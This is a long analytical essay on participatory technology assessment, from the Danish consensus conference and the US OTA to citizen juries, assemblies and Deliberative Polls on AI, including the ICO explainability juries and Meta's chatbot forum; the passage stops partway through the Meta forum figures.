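# Participatory technology assessment and citizen deliberation on AI

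## Technology assessment and the Danish consensus conference

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects on society, to inform decisions about it. It first developed in Washington as an expert practice, and experts still usually write the assessments, mainly for legislators. In participatory technology assessment, lay people also study the technology, question the specialists and give their own judgement. Denmark made this a regular practice from 1987 through the consensus conference, and governments, charities and AI companies have since adapted parts of that method to artificial intelligence.

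### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and closed it in 1995. From 1980 its budget stayed at about $31 million a year, adjusted for inflation, enough for 20 to 30 assessments annually. A typical study cost $700,000 to $1.4 million and took two years. Richard Sclove has campaigned for lay participation since the 1990s, but in *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010) he rates the OTA's work highly. Its reports were rigorous and detailed, and a review before publication kept them non-partisan. The OTA could also show that one study had helped the government save more than $500 million.

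Sclove objects to how the OTA handled values. Anyone assessing a technology has to decide which effects to study and what counts as a benefit. The OTA's analysts decided this by norms that official Washington took for granted, such as efficiency, convenience, economic growth and national security. Sclove thinks some norms are unavoidable, but he faults the OTA for presenting the results as neutral, which privileged some values without argument.

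Sclove also faults the OTA for never finding out what ordinary citizens would think. Its staff often replied that they did consult outsiders, since representatives of industry, universities and public-interest groups sat on their advisory panels. Sclove answers with the example of window screens, private cars and home air conditioning, which all helped to reduce socialising between American neighbours. Had the OTA studied them in advance, he argues, the consumer representative would have asked about cost and safety, the trade unionist about wages and the environmentalist about pollution, but probably nobody would have asked about the effect on relations between neighbours. However, Sclove picked this effect with hindsight and does not show that a lay panel would have caught it.

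There is also a reasonable case for leaving value judgements to politicians. Rush Holt, the physicist and congressman who led several attempts to revive the OTA, argued that every member of Congress already understands the social, moral and political sides of an issue, but that members avoid the science. If Holt is right, a legislature needs technical advice and can supply the judgement itself. His argument depends largely on whether members know what their voters would think of a technology that few voters have yet considered. Sclove argues that the OTA had no way to tell members this.

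Europeans took technology assessment in two new directions. Participatory assessment changes who judges a technology. In constructive technology assessment, which the Dutch scholars Johan Schot and Arie Rip did much to define, users, firms and other affected groups influence a design while engineers are still working on it. The purpose is to change the product rather than to judge a finished one.

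### How a consensus conference works

The Danish parliament, the Folketing, set up the Danish Board of Technology in 1986 to inform its own members and public debate. An act of 1995 made the Board permanent. The act, reprinted in Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), directed the Board to favour methods that involve individual members of the population directly in assessments, and it barred members of parliament from the governing board. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, traces the consensus conference to the American consensus development conference of 1977, at which experts assessed medical technologies. The Danes kept the format but gave lay people the central role.

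According to Sclove, the Board first picks a current, disputed topic that is broader than the toxicity of a single chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy. It then appoints a mixed steering committee, which might include an academic scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist, a member of a public-interest group and a project manager from the Board.

The Board then recruits a lay panel, a group of non-experts who learn about the issue, discuss it and report on it. It advertises in newspapers or writes to a random sample of about 2,000 people. Anyone interested sends a one-page letter giving their background and reasons for wanting to take part. The Board receives 100 to 200 replies and selects about 15 people who roughly match the Danish population demographically and have no significant prior knowledge of the topic or special interest in it. Panels have included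 homemakers, factory workers and garbage collectors as well as graduates.

The panel meets for two preparatory weekends. At the first, members discuss a background paper that the steering committee has screened, and they begin to draft questions. The Board then chooses experts to fit those questions, though in Hendriks's account the panel selects them from a list of candidates. This order lets the lay members decide what is relevant before any specialist has addressed them. At the second weekend, they read more and refine the questions, and the experts afterwards prepare answers in plain language.

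A four-day public forum follows in the parliament building. On the first day, each expert speaks for 20 to 30 minutes and takes questions. On the second day, the panel cross-examines the experts in public, and the experts then leave. The panel spends the rest of that day and all of the third writing its report. The Board provides secretarial help, but the panel has full control of the content. On the last morning, the experts may comment only to correct outright factual errors. The panel then presents the report at a national press conference.

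According to Hendriks, panel members commit eight days over roughly three months, and a conference costs $70,000 to $200,000, far less than an OTA study. It is less clear that a conference is faster. Sclove says that participatory exercises typically take two to twelve months, while Hendriks says that preparation alone takes six to eighteen.

The reports run to 15 to 30 pages, and the one from the 1992 conference on genetically engineered animals is fairly typical. The panel feared that patents on animals would encourage people to treat animals purely as objects, which might lead them to treat humans the same way. It also worried that altered animals released into the wild could outcompete native species or pass on unwanted traits. But it saw no significant ecological hazard in keeping engineered cows in a fenced field, and it endorsed freezing animal sperm and eggs to help preserve biodiversity.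 A poll asking whether respondents were for or against genetic engineering would not have recorded these distinctions.

### Evidence of influence

Consensus conferences are advisory, and the Folketing does not have to consider their reports. Sclove nevertheless credits the conferences of the late 1980s with influencing parliament's decisions to limit genetic screening in hiring and insurance, exclude genetically modified animals from the government's first biotechnology research programme, and prohibit the irradiation of food other than dry spices. *The Danish Board of Technology Foundation* (2010), an entry in Participedia, an online catalogue of participation projects, attributes a 1992 ban on requiring blood tests from job applicants partly to a conference.

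The decisions are public, but the evidence that the conferences caused them is weaker. The Participedia entry draws on an interview with a project manager at the Board, and Sclove thanks the Board's Lars Klüver for answering many questions. Neither account establishes what parliament would have done without a conference. Hendriks points out that parties, expert committees and interest groups advise on the same issues, so when their recommendations match the panel's, it is hard to tell whose advice had an effect.

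A European Commission study in 1991 found that public understanding of and support for national biotechnology policies were more widespread in Denmark than in other European countries. Sclove attributes this to the conferences and to more than 600 local debates that the Board subsidised. That may be right, but Denmark already had an unusually active tradition of public debate, and a comparison between countries cannot separate that tradition's effect from the Board's. About 35 percent of Danes had become acquainted with consensus conferences by 1995, which shows that the press conferences were effective publicity but is weak evidence of any wider influence.

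For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (1998), Simon Joss surveyed members of parliament by post and interviewed some in depth. Sclove reports that Joss found them generally appreciative, and that several pulled conference reports from their office shelves to show him. Joss himself concluded more cautiously that participation helps representative institutions assess technology but does not replace their assessment, and that it is more likely to work where civil society is strong. A European study summarised by Participedia had a less favourable result. Three quarters of members knew the method, and about half of those had attended a conference, but only 13 percent of those who knew it, or roughly one in ten of all members, thought that conferences sometimes led to parliamentary debates or initiatives.

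Conferences could also have effects outside parliament. According to Sclove, the Danish biotechnology company Novo Nordisk re-evaluated its research strategy in the early 1990s after a panel deplored the design of animals to suit industrial farming but supported genetic engineering against incurable disease. Overall, the evidence suggests that the conferences contributed fairly reliably to debate in Denmark and occasionally influenced legislation.

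### Volunteers, agreement and the experts

Sclove concedes that a panel is not a random sample, since every member was literate and motivated enough to answer an invitation. If 2,000 invitations bring in 100 to 200 replies, at least nine in ten of the people invited never enter the pool. The Board can balance the panel by age, sex and occupation, but only by choosing among the people who replied.

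Even a perfect lottery would not make a panel of 15 people statistically representative, because the sample is too small. If one Dane in ten holds a certain view, about a fifth of random panels of that size will include nobody who holds it (0.9 to the fifteenth power is 0.21). Hendriks accordingly claims that these panels are demographically diverse, not that they are statistically representative. A panel's report can show which considerations a varied group of willing participants found important after studying the issue, but it can't show what share of Danes would agree.

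The German planning cell, which Peter Dienel developed in the early 1970s, involves more people than a consensus conference. Organisers run the same four-day programme with many separate groups of about 25 people. A Bavarian project on consumer protection in 2001 and 2002 had 18 such groups and 425 participants. Because so many groups cannot write one text together, staff have to merge their results. The reports are therefore more quantitative and have fewer of the qualifications that made the Danish animals report worth reading.

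The search for consensus may also hide disagreement. Perko (2025), in *The Danish Consensus Conference*, explains that agreement should emerge from discussion, without a majority vote or negotiation. The panel may list the points on which it still disagrees. But it has less than two days to write its report before a press conference, and a member who is tired or outnumbered may accept a sentence they disagree with. Outsiders have no way to check whether this happened. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, a study of a conference held in May 2003, notes that no records of the panel's discussions exist and that researchers had no access to them. Citizens' assemblies, which are larger, vote on their recommendations, so there is at least a count of how many members supported each one.

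Anders Blok was more interested in the experts. The 2003 conference he studied was about environmental economics as a policy tool, including the practice of putting a money value on clean air or a lost habitat so that officials can weigh it against other costs. A Finance Ministry report on the costs and benefits of environmental policy had made the subject topical. Unlike most consensus conferences, which assess a technology, this one assessed the methods of a profession. Economists had to justify shared assumptions that they seldom needed to defend. The panel had no reason to accept these assumptions, and dissenting experts disputed the economists' answers. Blok judged that the economists failed to persuade the panel, largely because they did not reflect on their own values.

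This is close to Sclove's criticism of the OTA, and it is good evidence that lay people can find the value judgement in a technical method. However, Blok relied on conference documents, his observations from the audience and an interview with the Board's coordinator, so he had to infer from the panel's final statement which experts had persuaded it. The challenge also depended on the presence of critics. A planning committee draws up the list of possible experts, and if it had listed only like-minded economists, there would probably have been much less dispute.

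### Scenario workshops

The Board developed a second method, the scenario workshop, for problems that people already recognise and could address locally. Residents, policy-makers, business representatives and experts, all from the area concerned, work together to produce a plan. The method has much in common with constructive assessment, because users and makers of a technology shape it together early on.

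*Scenario workshops and urban planning in Denmark* (Andersen and Jæger, 2001) describes how a scenario workshop is run. Organisers write several scenarios in advance, each solving the problem with different technology and social values. Over about two days, participants first criticise the scenarios from their own experience. They may take whatever elements they like, but do not vote for a favourite or guess which scenario is most likely. They then draft their own vision, identify the financial, organisational or political barriers to it, and write an action plan that assigns responsibilities.

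The first case, in 1992, concerned ecologically sustainable housing in four Danish communities. Each scenario described a day in a family's life in 2010. In one, Knud Hansen calls his kitchen from his mobile phone on the way home, and the freezer passes a ready-made eco-meal to the microwave. The scenarios differed on whether public authorities or the market would drive change, and on whether savings would come from devices or new habits. Every participant attended two workshops of 20 to 25 people, the first with their counterparts from the other communities and the second with a mixed group from their own. The workshops led to a national plan for urban ecology, presented in January 1993, which the environment ministry partly implemented. Participants reported that the exercise had improved local dialogue. Nobody monitored long-term changes in the four communities, so the plan is the only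 well-established result.

The European Union has since used a related method on AI. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Outcome of Foresight workshops* describes two workshops in 2024 that followed the European Commission's foresight method rather than the Danish one. The first produced four scenarios for AI in the workplace, and the second an ideal vision for 2035.

### Spread abroad and the end of state funding

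By 2010 organisers had used the consensus conference dozens of times in at least 16 countries besides Denmark, including Argentina, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Hendriks finds little evidence that these conferences had substantive effects on policy outside Denmark. The Danish Board had regular contact with parliamentary committees, while the hosts elsewhere were often museums, research institutes or advocacy groups, and some conferences reported after the government had decided. The choice of question also mattered, even where a parliamentary office was in charge. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares a Swiss conference on electricity with a French one on genetically modified food, both held in 1998, and concludes that their democratic content depended heavily on how the organisers first framed the issue.

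Denmark then withdrew its own support. On 15 November 2011 all the parties in the Folketing agreed to add 300 million kroner to the national research reserve, partly by ending the Board's grant, which was 10.5 million kroner that year. Three days later EPTA (2011), the network of European parliamentary technology assessment offices, protested in an open letter to the parliament's president. The act abolishing the Board, Folketinget's *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), received royal assent on 18 June 2012.

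In *Svar på L 79*, the research minister, Morten Østergaard (2012), gave the need to finance the research reserve as the reason, and he refused the Board's successor a fixed state grant on the same ground. But the grant covered less than 4 percent of the increase, so this need hardly explains why the parties chose this item. A 2013 entry in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* points to a decade of sharp division between left and right that had reduced the demand for independent assessments. The entry also reports that members of parliament generally held the Board's work in high regard, but no party insisted on funding it.

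The Board continued as a private foundation funded by commissions, including World Wide Views, a series of same-day consultations in many countries. According to EPTA's *Denmark*, it merged with another participation company in 2023 and took the name Democracy X in 2024. Its recent work includes a dialogue on generative AI, described in *De unges stemme i samtalen om generativ AI* (Holm, Neuhaus and Bitsch, 2025). In the dialogue, 361 students, nearly all aged 16 to 25, gave their views at school and college through a digital platform. Half asked for more knowledge about the technology and for society to take a public position on its use, and a fifth asked specifically for rules. Holm, Neuhaus and Bitsch state that the students were not a representative sample of young Danes.

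## Citizen panels on AI and what became of their recommendations

The Danish example reached Britain at a bad time for its science policy. Ministers had insisted in 1990 that beef was safe to eat, and in 1996 they had to admit that the cattle disease BSE had probably infected people. According to *Nations at ease with radical knowledge* (Horst and Irwin, 2010), a House of Lords committee studying the loss of trust in science visited only two foreign countries, the United States and Denmark. In 2000 the committee recommended that officials make direct dialogue with the public a normal part of their work. Two large attempts followed. Most of the interested parties had already taken sides by the time of the first, on genetically modified crops, and there was still little to decide when the other was held, on nanotechnology.

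### GM Nation

GM Nation? was a national debate in June and July 2003 on whether British farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially. An advisory commission had proposed the debate, and the government paid for it. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), the debate's official evaluators, recount in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* that by then shops had withdrawn a modified tomato paste, scientists had quarrelled in public over modified potatoes, and campaigners had attacked the government's trial crops.

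Anyone could attend the meetings. Six national events drew about 1,000 people, and local authorities and voluntary groups held more than 600 others. About 20,000 people took part altogether, and the organisers received 36,553 questionnaires. Because open meetings attract people who already care about a subject, the organisers also recruited 77 members of the public from a broad range of backgrounds. They met in ten closed groups, spent two weeks reading and keeping diaries, and then met again.

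The recruited groups also opposed early commercial growing of modified crops, but they were less certain. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, they wanted delay, whereas just over half of the open participants wanted no modified crops in Britain under any circumstances. The recruited groups were more willing to see benefits, such as cheaper medicines. After two weeks of study, they were more convinced of the medical benefits and more worried about the risks.

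The evaluators commissioned a separate survey of 1,363 people, in which only 36 percent opposed genetically modified food (FoodNavigator, *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report*, 2004). Ipsos' *GM Food*, which summarises the same survey, reports that 85 percent thought too little was known about long-term health effects, but 56 percent thought modified crops could benefit developing countries. Most of the public therefore had doubts about modified food but did not oppose it. Yet the Conservative spokesman told the House of Commons that the debate had shown 90 percent of the public to be against commercial growing, a figure that came from a questionnaire anyone could fill in, not from an opinion poll.

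He was answering the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, whose statement of 9 March 2004 is in Hansard (2004), the official record of parliament. Beckett agreed in principle to the commercial growing of one modified maize, with conditions, and opposed the modified beet and oilseed rape, based on trials of how the crops and their weedkillers affected farmland wildlife. Asked what the point of the debate had been, she said the commission had intended it to explore people's concerns and never as a referendum. She added that the government's rules provided the strong regulation and clear labelling people had asked for. *Cautious OK to GM maize but company pulls out*, in Liability Risk and Insurance, reported that the company behind the maize withdrew soon after her statement.

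Another minister, Elliot Morley, told the Commons in May that the public response had shaped the government's own (Hansard, 2004). Rowe and colleagues, however, judged the debate's influence minor, because the government made policy on other grounds with no clear input from the results. Michael Meacher, who lost his post as an environment minister in the summer of 2003, later said in an Open University recording that the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate". He was hardly neutral, but the organisers did have to fight for a larger budget and more time.

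### Nanotechnology and upstream engagement

Officials concluded that they had asked the public too late. Upstream engagement means consulting the public while researchers and funders are still shaping a technology, before products and investments fix its course. Rogers-Hayden (2007) explains in *Moving engagement upstream* that, in theory, people can then still influence the main decisions and talk before opinion polarises. Nanotechnology, which works with materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, became the test case after two British academies called in 2004 for early public dialogue about it.

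Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday (2007), in *Democratic technologies?*, studied six British projects. They found that participants raised useful questions and scientists had a chance to reflect on the social side of their work, but that it was difficult to connect the discussions to decisions in the institutions that funded or regulated the research. Some of the projects were partly experiments in method. According to the Environment Agency's *A people's inquiry on nanotechnology*, the government funded a set of four, the NanoDialogues, to test whether upstream engagement was useful.

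The public also found it hard to discuss products that did not yet exist. Members of the UK Nanojury, a citizens' jury, chose to discuss young people and exclusion, while its funders and organisers chose its other topic, nanotechnology. *The UK Nanojury as 'upstream' public engagement* concludes that the discussion of nanotechnology had little connection with people's everyday lives. The DEEPEN project, a European study of nanotechnology and public participation, therefore advised organisers to stop holding open-ended conversations about speculative futures and to ask about research already under way.

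Even a clear recommendation needed someone to receive it. Gavelin and colleagues asked the government to publish maps of who was responsible for funding and regulating new areas of science, which suggests that outsiders could not easily find this out. They also proposed that institutions reply formally to each exercise within a reasonable time, saying what they would and would not take forward, and why. Few later panels on AI have been promised a formal reply of this kind.

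### The juries on explaining AI decisions

Britain's early public deliberation on AI took the form of dialogues, in which members of the public discuss a technology with specialists, usually without a vote. Sciencewise, a government programme, helps public bodies commission them. In 2017 the Royal Society, the national academy of science, published the results of a dialogue on machine learning. Participants judged each use of the technology separately, which is sensible but gives a regulator little to act on.

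The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, asked two citizens' juries the much narrower question of whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate. In 2018 the government had told the ICO to write guidance, with the Alan Turing Institute, on how organisations should explain AI decisions to the people affected. The ICO then commissioned the juries with a patient-safety research centre in Manchester.

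The juries, each with 18 people, met for five days in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that 451 people applied, that nearly all of the chosen jurors had applied through a jobs website, and that each juror received £500 plus expenses. The organisers matched the jurors to the English population by age, sex, ethnicity and education. They also tried to match them to a national survey on how comfortable people were with automated decisions, so that enthusiasts would not be overrepresented.

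On the first two days the jurors heard a neutral account of the trade-off, then heard from a lawyer, an advocate for accuracy and an advocate for explanation. They then chose between three imaginary AI systems for each of four situations: diagnosing a stroke, matching a donated kidney to a patient, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. System A was right 75 percent of the time, and a person could trace its reasoning from start to end. System B was right 85 percent of the time and could show which factors mattered but not how. System C was right 95 percent of the time and gave no explanation. The 36 jurors voted as follows.

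| Situation | System A (75%, full explanation) | System B (85%, partial explanation) | System C (95%, no explanation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job shortlisting | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Offender rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In medicine the jurors thought mainly about the harm from a wrong answer. They reasoned that an accurate system would save lives and waste fewer kidneys, and that a patient could do little with an explanation because the medical facts behind the decision were mostly beyond the patient's control. Jurors in Coventry said in discussion, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Thirteen of the 36 thought it at least fairly important for a kidney patient to receive an explanation, but nearly all chose System C anyway.

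The jurors thought a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to improve the next application or to challenge an unfair decision. They also thought accuracy mattered less in hiring, since there may be no single best person for a job. In criminal justice they worried that the data would be biased, and some doubted that any system could judge whether a person would reoffend. A few thought instead that System C would remove the prejudices of individual police officers. The two juries mostly agreed, except on hiring, where Manchester split evenly between the systems and 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose System B.

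The votes depend on the trade-off that the organisers set, in which each step down in explanation raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. Jurors who accepted less explanation for that gain might have refused it for a gain of two points, but the juries never considered a gap smaller than 10. The ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019) notes that some experts consider this a false choice, because there are ways to explain highly accurate systems. Van der Veer and colleagues add that simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones. They also point out that the medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses on hiring and policing worked in those fields. Hearing from a patient may have made accuracy seem more urgent, and no rejected applicant or offender spoke for the people affected by the other decisions.

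The ICO used the result in its interim report, where it concluded that no single kind of explanation would suit every decision. It listed factors that should determine what people receive, including the decision's urgency and impact and whether the person could change anything in response. It took the findings to three meetings with industry, where participants generally considered the jurors' demands modest and achievable. Under the 2020 guidance, organisations should consider the context and the effect on the individual. The ICO suggested that patients might want a different kind of explanation, such as evidence that someone had checked the system's safety, and did not conclude from the medical votes that hospitals could explain nothing.

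This is the clearest route from a panel to an official document in the British cases. The claim of influence comes from people involved in the project, since ICO staff were among van der Veer's co-authors, but it is believable because the same factors appear in the jurors' reasons and in the ICO's plans for the guidance. The juries had an advantage over the nanotechnology projects because the body that asked the question was about to write guidance on it.

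### Panels that nobody in government had asked for

Independent organisations convened the next two British panels. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, brought together 50 people as the Citizens' Biometrics Council to consider technologies such as facial recognition. They made 30 recommendations, including stronger legislation and an independent body to oversee these technologies. The Institute had set up the council on its own initiative, so the government received recommendations it had not requested.

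Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, took the 11 members of its People's Panel on AI to events around the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The panel made seven recommendations, including one for a global body on AI with citizens among its members. Connected by Data also hoped to reach the wider public, but Davies admits in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* that the group did not get the mainstream press coverage it wanted.

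### Belgium, Switzerland and Snohomish County

The Belgian government organised a citizen panel on AI as part of its presidency of the European Union in early 2024. Sixty randomly selected people met over three weekends and produced nine messages. At the three-hour launch, panel members presented their findings and then questioned a Belgian minister, members of the European Parliament and industry representatives. Davies, who attended, describes no commitment to adopt any of the messages, and people in the room were still asking what would happen to the work next.

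The timing was also poor. One of the panel's messages was that the EU's AI Act should treat deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) as high risk, but European negotiators had agreed the main text of the Act in December 2023, before the panel met. As with GM Nation, the organisers asked for opinions when the most relevant decision was nearly complete.

The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised a citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva and funded it jointly with a private foundation. No public authority commissioned it. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers sent 7,000 letters, received 734 completed surveys and found 177 people who were willing and able to attend. They selected 40 of these people by weighted lottery, and the group met for four days in November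 2025. Its 20 proposals included a federal office for AI, a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. The organisers call the results a "working basis" for further discussion, and no official body had to reply.

Because EPFL develops AI, its neutrality as host is open to question. A professor from the EPFL centre gave the introductory lecture, and one proposal was for lasting public funding of AI research, with EPFL as an example. The participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they evidently did not feel manipulated, but they could not easily have noticed any subject the lectures left out.

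Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, asked a panel of residents how the county government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected residents deliberated for about 25 hours each over three weekends in 2026 and approved 35 of more than 50 draft recommendations. New America, a think tank involved in the project, does not report that the county has adopted any of them or set a deadline for replying. The county can change how its own departments use AI without waiting for a national law, so residents will be able to check whether it follows the recommendations.

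### Legitimacy without power

Critics suspect that governments hold these exercises to make a policy look democratic without giving anything up. Maja Horst and Alan Irwin describe how European policy documents came to present public scepticism as an obstacle and deliberation as the way to remove it. In its 2004 science strategy, for example, the British government wanted early debate partly because public scepticism might otherwise hold technologies back. If that is the aim, a panel succeeds when people stop objecting, even if nobody follows its advice. The sociologist Brian Wynne, a leading proponent of upstream engagement, protested that officials had misunderstood the idea. He wanted such engagement to question the social assumptions within science, not to predict where trouble would arise.

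Ordinary consultations have a similar weakness. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined government requests for comment on AI in Australia (510 submissions), the United States (326) and Colombia (73). The governments did not appear responsive to the submissions. The paper uses a scale of participation that runs from informing the public to empowering it, which means promising to carry out whatever the public decides. No panel on AI described here came with a promise close to that.

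The critics are therefore right that the panels had little power, but it is less clear that the panels gave governments much legitimacy. GM Nation embarrassed ministers by giving their opponents a figure to quote. The Belgian panel complained in its report that the country's media had shown little interest, so it is unlikely to have reassured many Belgians.

The ICO juries had influence, but only within limits that the ICO and its partners had set. Jurors chose among three automated systems, so none could vote to leave hiring or policing to humans. A commissioner can accept every recommendation from such a jury without risking its main plan. This is probably a better argument for the critics than the many reports that officials ignored. Letting jurors choose the question would weaken the commissioner's control, but the Nanojury's members used that freedom to discuss something else.

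Organisers have reasonable replies. Davies says that panels are one tool among many and need continued advocacy to have an effect. Horst and Irwin themselves warn against judging an exercise only by its effect on policy. There is also a democratic reason to keep panels advisory, since voters can neither elect nor remove their members. The formal reply that Gavelin and colleagues recommended would leave decisions with officials, who would have to say publicly when they rejected a recommendation and why.

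### Two proposals from 2026

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to give public deliberation a regular place in international talks. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, and Connected by Data runs its interim secretariat. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next meeting of the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It is also designing a toolkit to help communities hold their own assemblies and contribute to the global discussion.

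A permanent place in the UN dialogue would give the citizens someone to address, but the dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot regulate anyone, so they would be advising a body that itself only advises. The results of local assemblies would also be hard to combine if each community recruits in its own way and discusses its own question, and places with well-funded organisers would contribute more. Davies reports from interviews about a global assembly that people in many parts of the world object to treating European initiatives as the template for everyone else.

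The political scientist Hélène Landemore wants a citizens' assembly to decide how fast frontier AI should advance. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), she and Audrey Tang, who organised public deliberations on AI as Taiwan's digital minister, argue that AI companies, and the American and Chinese governments, would each prefer a shared slowdown to a race but do not trust their rivals to slow down too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions, but each is tempted to leave for a hare, a smaller but certain meal.

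Whether two rivals slow down depends on how much each trusts the other to do the same. Suppose, for illustration, that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each, that racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and that slowing down alone is worth 0. Slowing down is then the better choice only if the other side is more than 75 percent likely to slow down too. Neither side has to be forced, but each needs good evidence about the other. Landemore and Tang think this requires both inspection of the companies' systems and a witness that every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promished access to outside evaluators, but the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, which will not reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both companies and states.

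The argument depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing while the other side slows down were worth 5 instead of 3, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did, and assurance would not change that. Some people in Washington and Beijing may well see a lead in AI this way. Even if Landemore and Tang are right about the payoffs, citizens cannot inspect a secret computing project, so they would have to rely on the same evaluators whose independence is in doubt. A representative assembly would also need many members from China, and it is hard to see how organisers could recruit them without the Chinese government's cooperation, or how American officials would then trust the result.

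## Measuring how opinion on AI changes with deliberation

A citizens' jury or assembly gives its commissioner a list of recommendations. Other organisers want figures, such as the share of people who hold a view after studying a subject, or how much discussion changed their views. Readers can compare these figures across countries or years only if all participants answer the same questions, which the organisers have to write before discussion begins.

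### The same day in 38 countries

The Danish Board of Technology organized World Wide Views on Global Warming. On 26 September 2009, about 4,000 people in 38 countries attended day-long meetings on the questions that governments would negotiate at the UN climate conference in Copenhagen that December. *Communities of fate and the challenges of international public participation* (Einsiedel, 2013) draws on the Canadian meeting and on interviews with 12 managers from other countries.

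Each country's team aimed to bring together about 100 people, and all the teams used the same background document. For each of the day's four themes, participants watched a video, talked in groups of six to eight with a facilitator, and voted on multiple-choice questions. The teams uploaded their results to one site, so anyone could compare countries as the votes came in.

Among Canadian participants, 44 percent thought that large developing economies such as China should have the same short-term emissions targets as rich countries, compared with only 28 percent of Australian participants. Even with random samples of 100, chance can easily produce a gap of up to about 13 points, so this gap of 16 is probably real. But the votes do not show why the two groups differed, or why three in ten participants in Delhi were very concerned about climate change, compared with 83 percent in Bangalore.

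The Canadian team asked to add material on Canadian policy. The Board refused, to keep the results comparable, and the Canadians held an extra session after the international programme finished. Half of the managers whom Einsiedel interviewed found the strict procedure contentious, and one reported that people felt they were in a "foreign strait-jacket". Another said that nobody in their country would normally read 40 pages on a subject. Many teams in poorer countries could not afford to recruit hard-to-reach groups or train facilitators properly, so the meetings were rather different even though they followed the same manual.

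World Wide Views also asked its questions only once, after the discussion, so its results can't show whether opinions changed. If 44 percent of the Canadians chose an answer, perhaps 44 percent would have chosen it beforehand.

### How a Deliberative Poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, introduced the Deliberative Poll in the 1990s to measure how people's opinions change when they deliberate. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the procedure. The organisers survey a sample of the population, typically 200 to 300 people and as close to random as possible. They give participants balanced briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. Participants then discuss the proposals in small groups, whose moderators may not express opinions, correct false statements or take a show of hands.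 Each group prepares questions for a panel of experts. Participants do not have to reach agreement, and they all answer the survey again at the end. A control group that answers both surveys but does not deliberate shows how much opinion would have changed anyway.

Since 2018 Stanford has also run these polls on its own video platform, where software moderates the discussion. It manages a queue of speakers, prompts quiet participants and lets the group vote on when to move on. In a Finnish experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, meet by video with a human moderator, or use the platform. Opinion shifted by similar amounts in all three groups, which is good evidence that using software as the moderator does not undermine the method.

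Fishkin argues that ordinary polls on unfamiliar subjects record opinions people have barely formed. Few citizens have a reason to study policy closely, since one person's view hardly affects the outcome. A Deliberative Poll estimates what the public would think if it considered the subject with balanced information and a fair hearing for each side. The method seems well suited to AI, which most people use or read about but haven't studied.

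It is less clear how much participants learn. At a forum on AI glasses in November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), which Fishkin directs, tested 319 Americans before and after they deliberated. The share who could define a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact, rose from 38 to 55 percent. But the share who knew what kind of data these models use rose only from 12 to 13 percent, and fewer than half could say afterwards how models learn.

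Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises an earlier Deliberative Poll, with a control group, on using AI to resettle refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive overall after learning about these uses. What participants learn can change their opinions, so whoever writes the briefing materials has a lot of influence. Organisers therefore ask outside advisers to check the materials for balance.

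### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that the more deliberation changes participants' minds, the less they think like the public they are supposed to represent. In her view, citizens who still hold the original opinion have not heard the arguments that persuaded the participants, and have no obvious reason to defer to the participants' conclusions.

Fishkin replies that the sample came from the whole public, so its conclusions represent what the public would think if it deliberated too. He also suggests publicising the participants' reasons so that other people can judge them, and eventually having far more people deliberate. He and Bruce Ackerman have proposed a national Deliberation Day before elections, and software moderation would make this much cheaper.

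The claim about what the public would think justifies treating a poll as evidence, but it doesn't show why someone who disagrees should accept a decision based on the poll. Publishing the reasons is a better answer to Lafont, because they could persuade that person. Her objection probably matters less when a company wants advice on a product than when a government uses a poll to justify a law.

### Meta's forum on chatbots

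Meta has become one of the method's main sponsors. According to Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), its first full Community Forum, on bullying in virtual reality, involved over 6,000 people in 32 countries. In October 2023, Meta held another with Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, on how AI chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the figures in unusual detail.

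The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part in the forum. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the other 1,502 as controls. The forum had 1,545 participants, and 1,108 controls completed both surveys.

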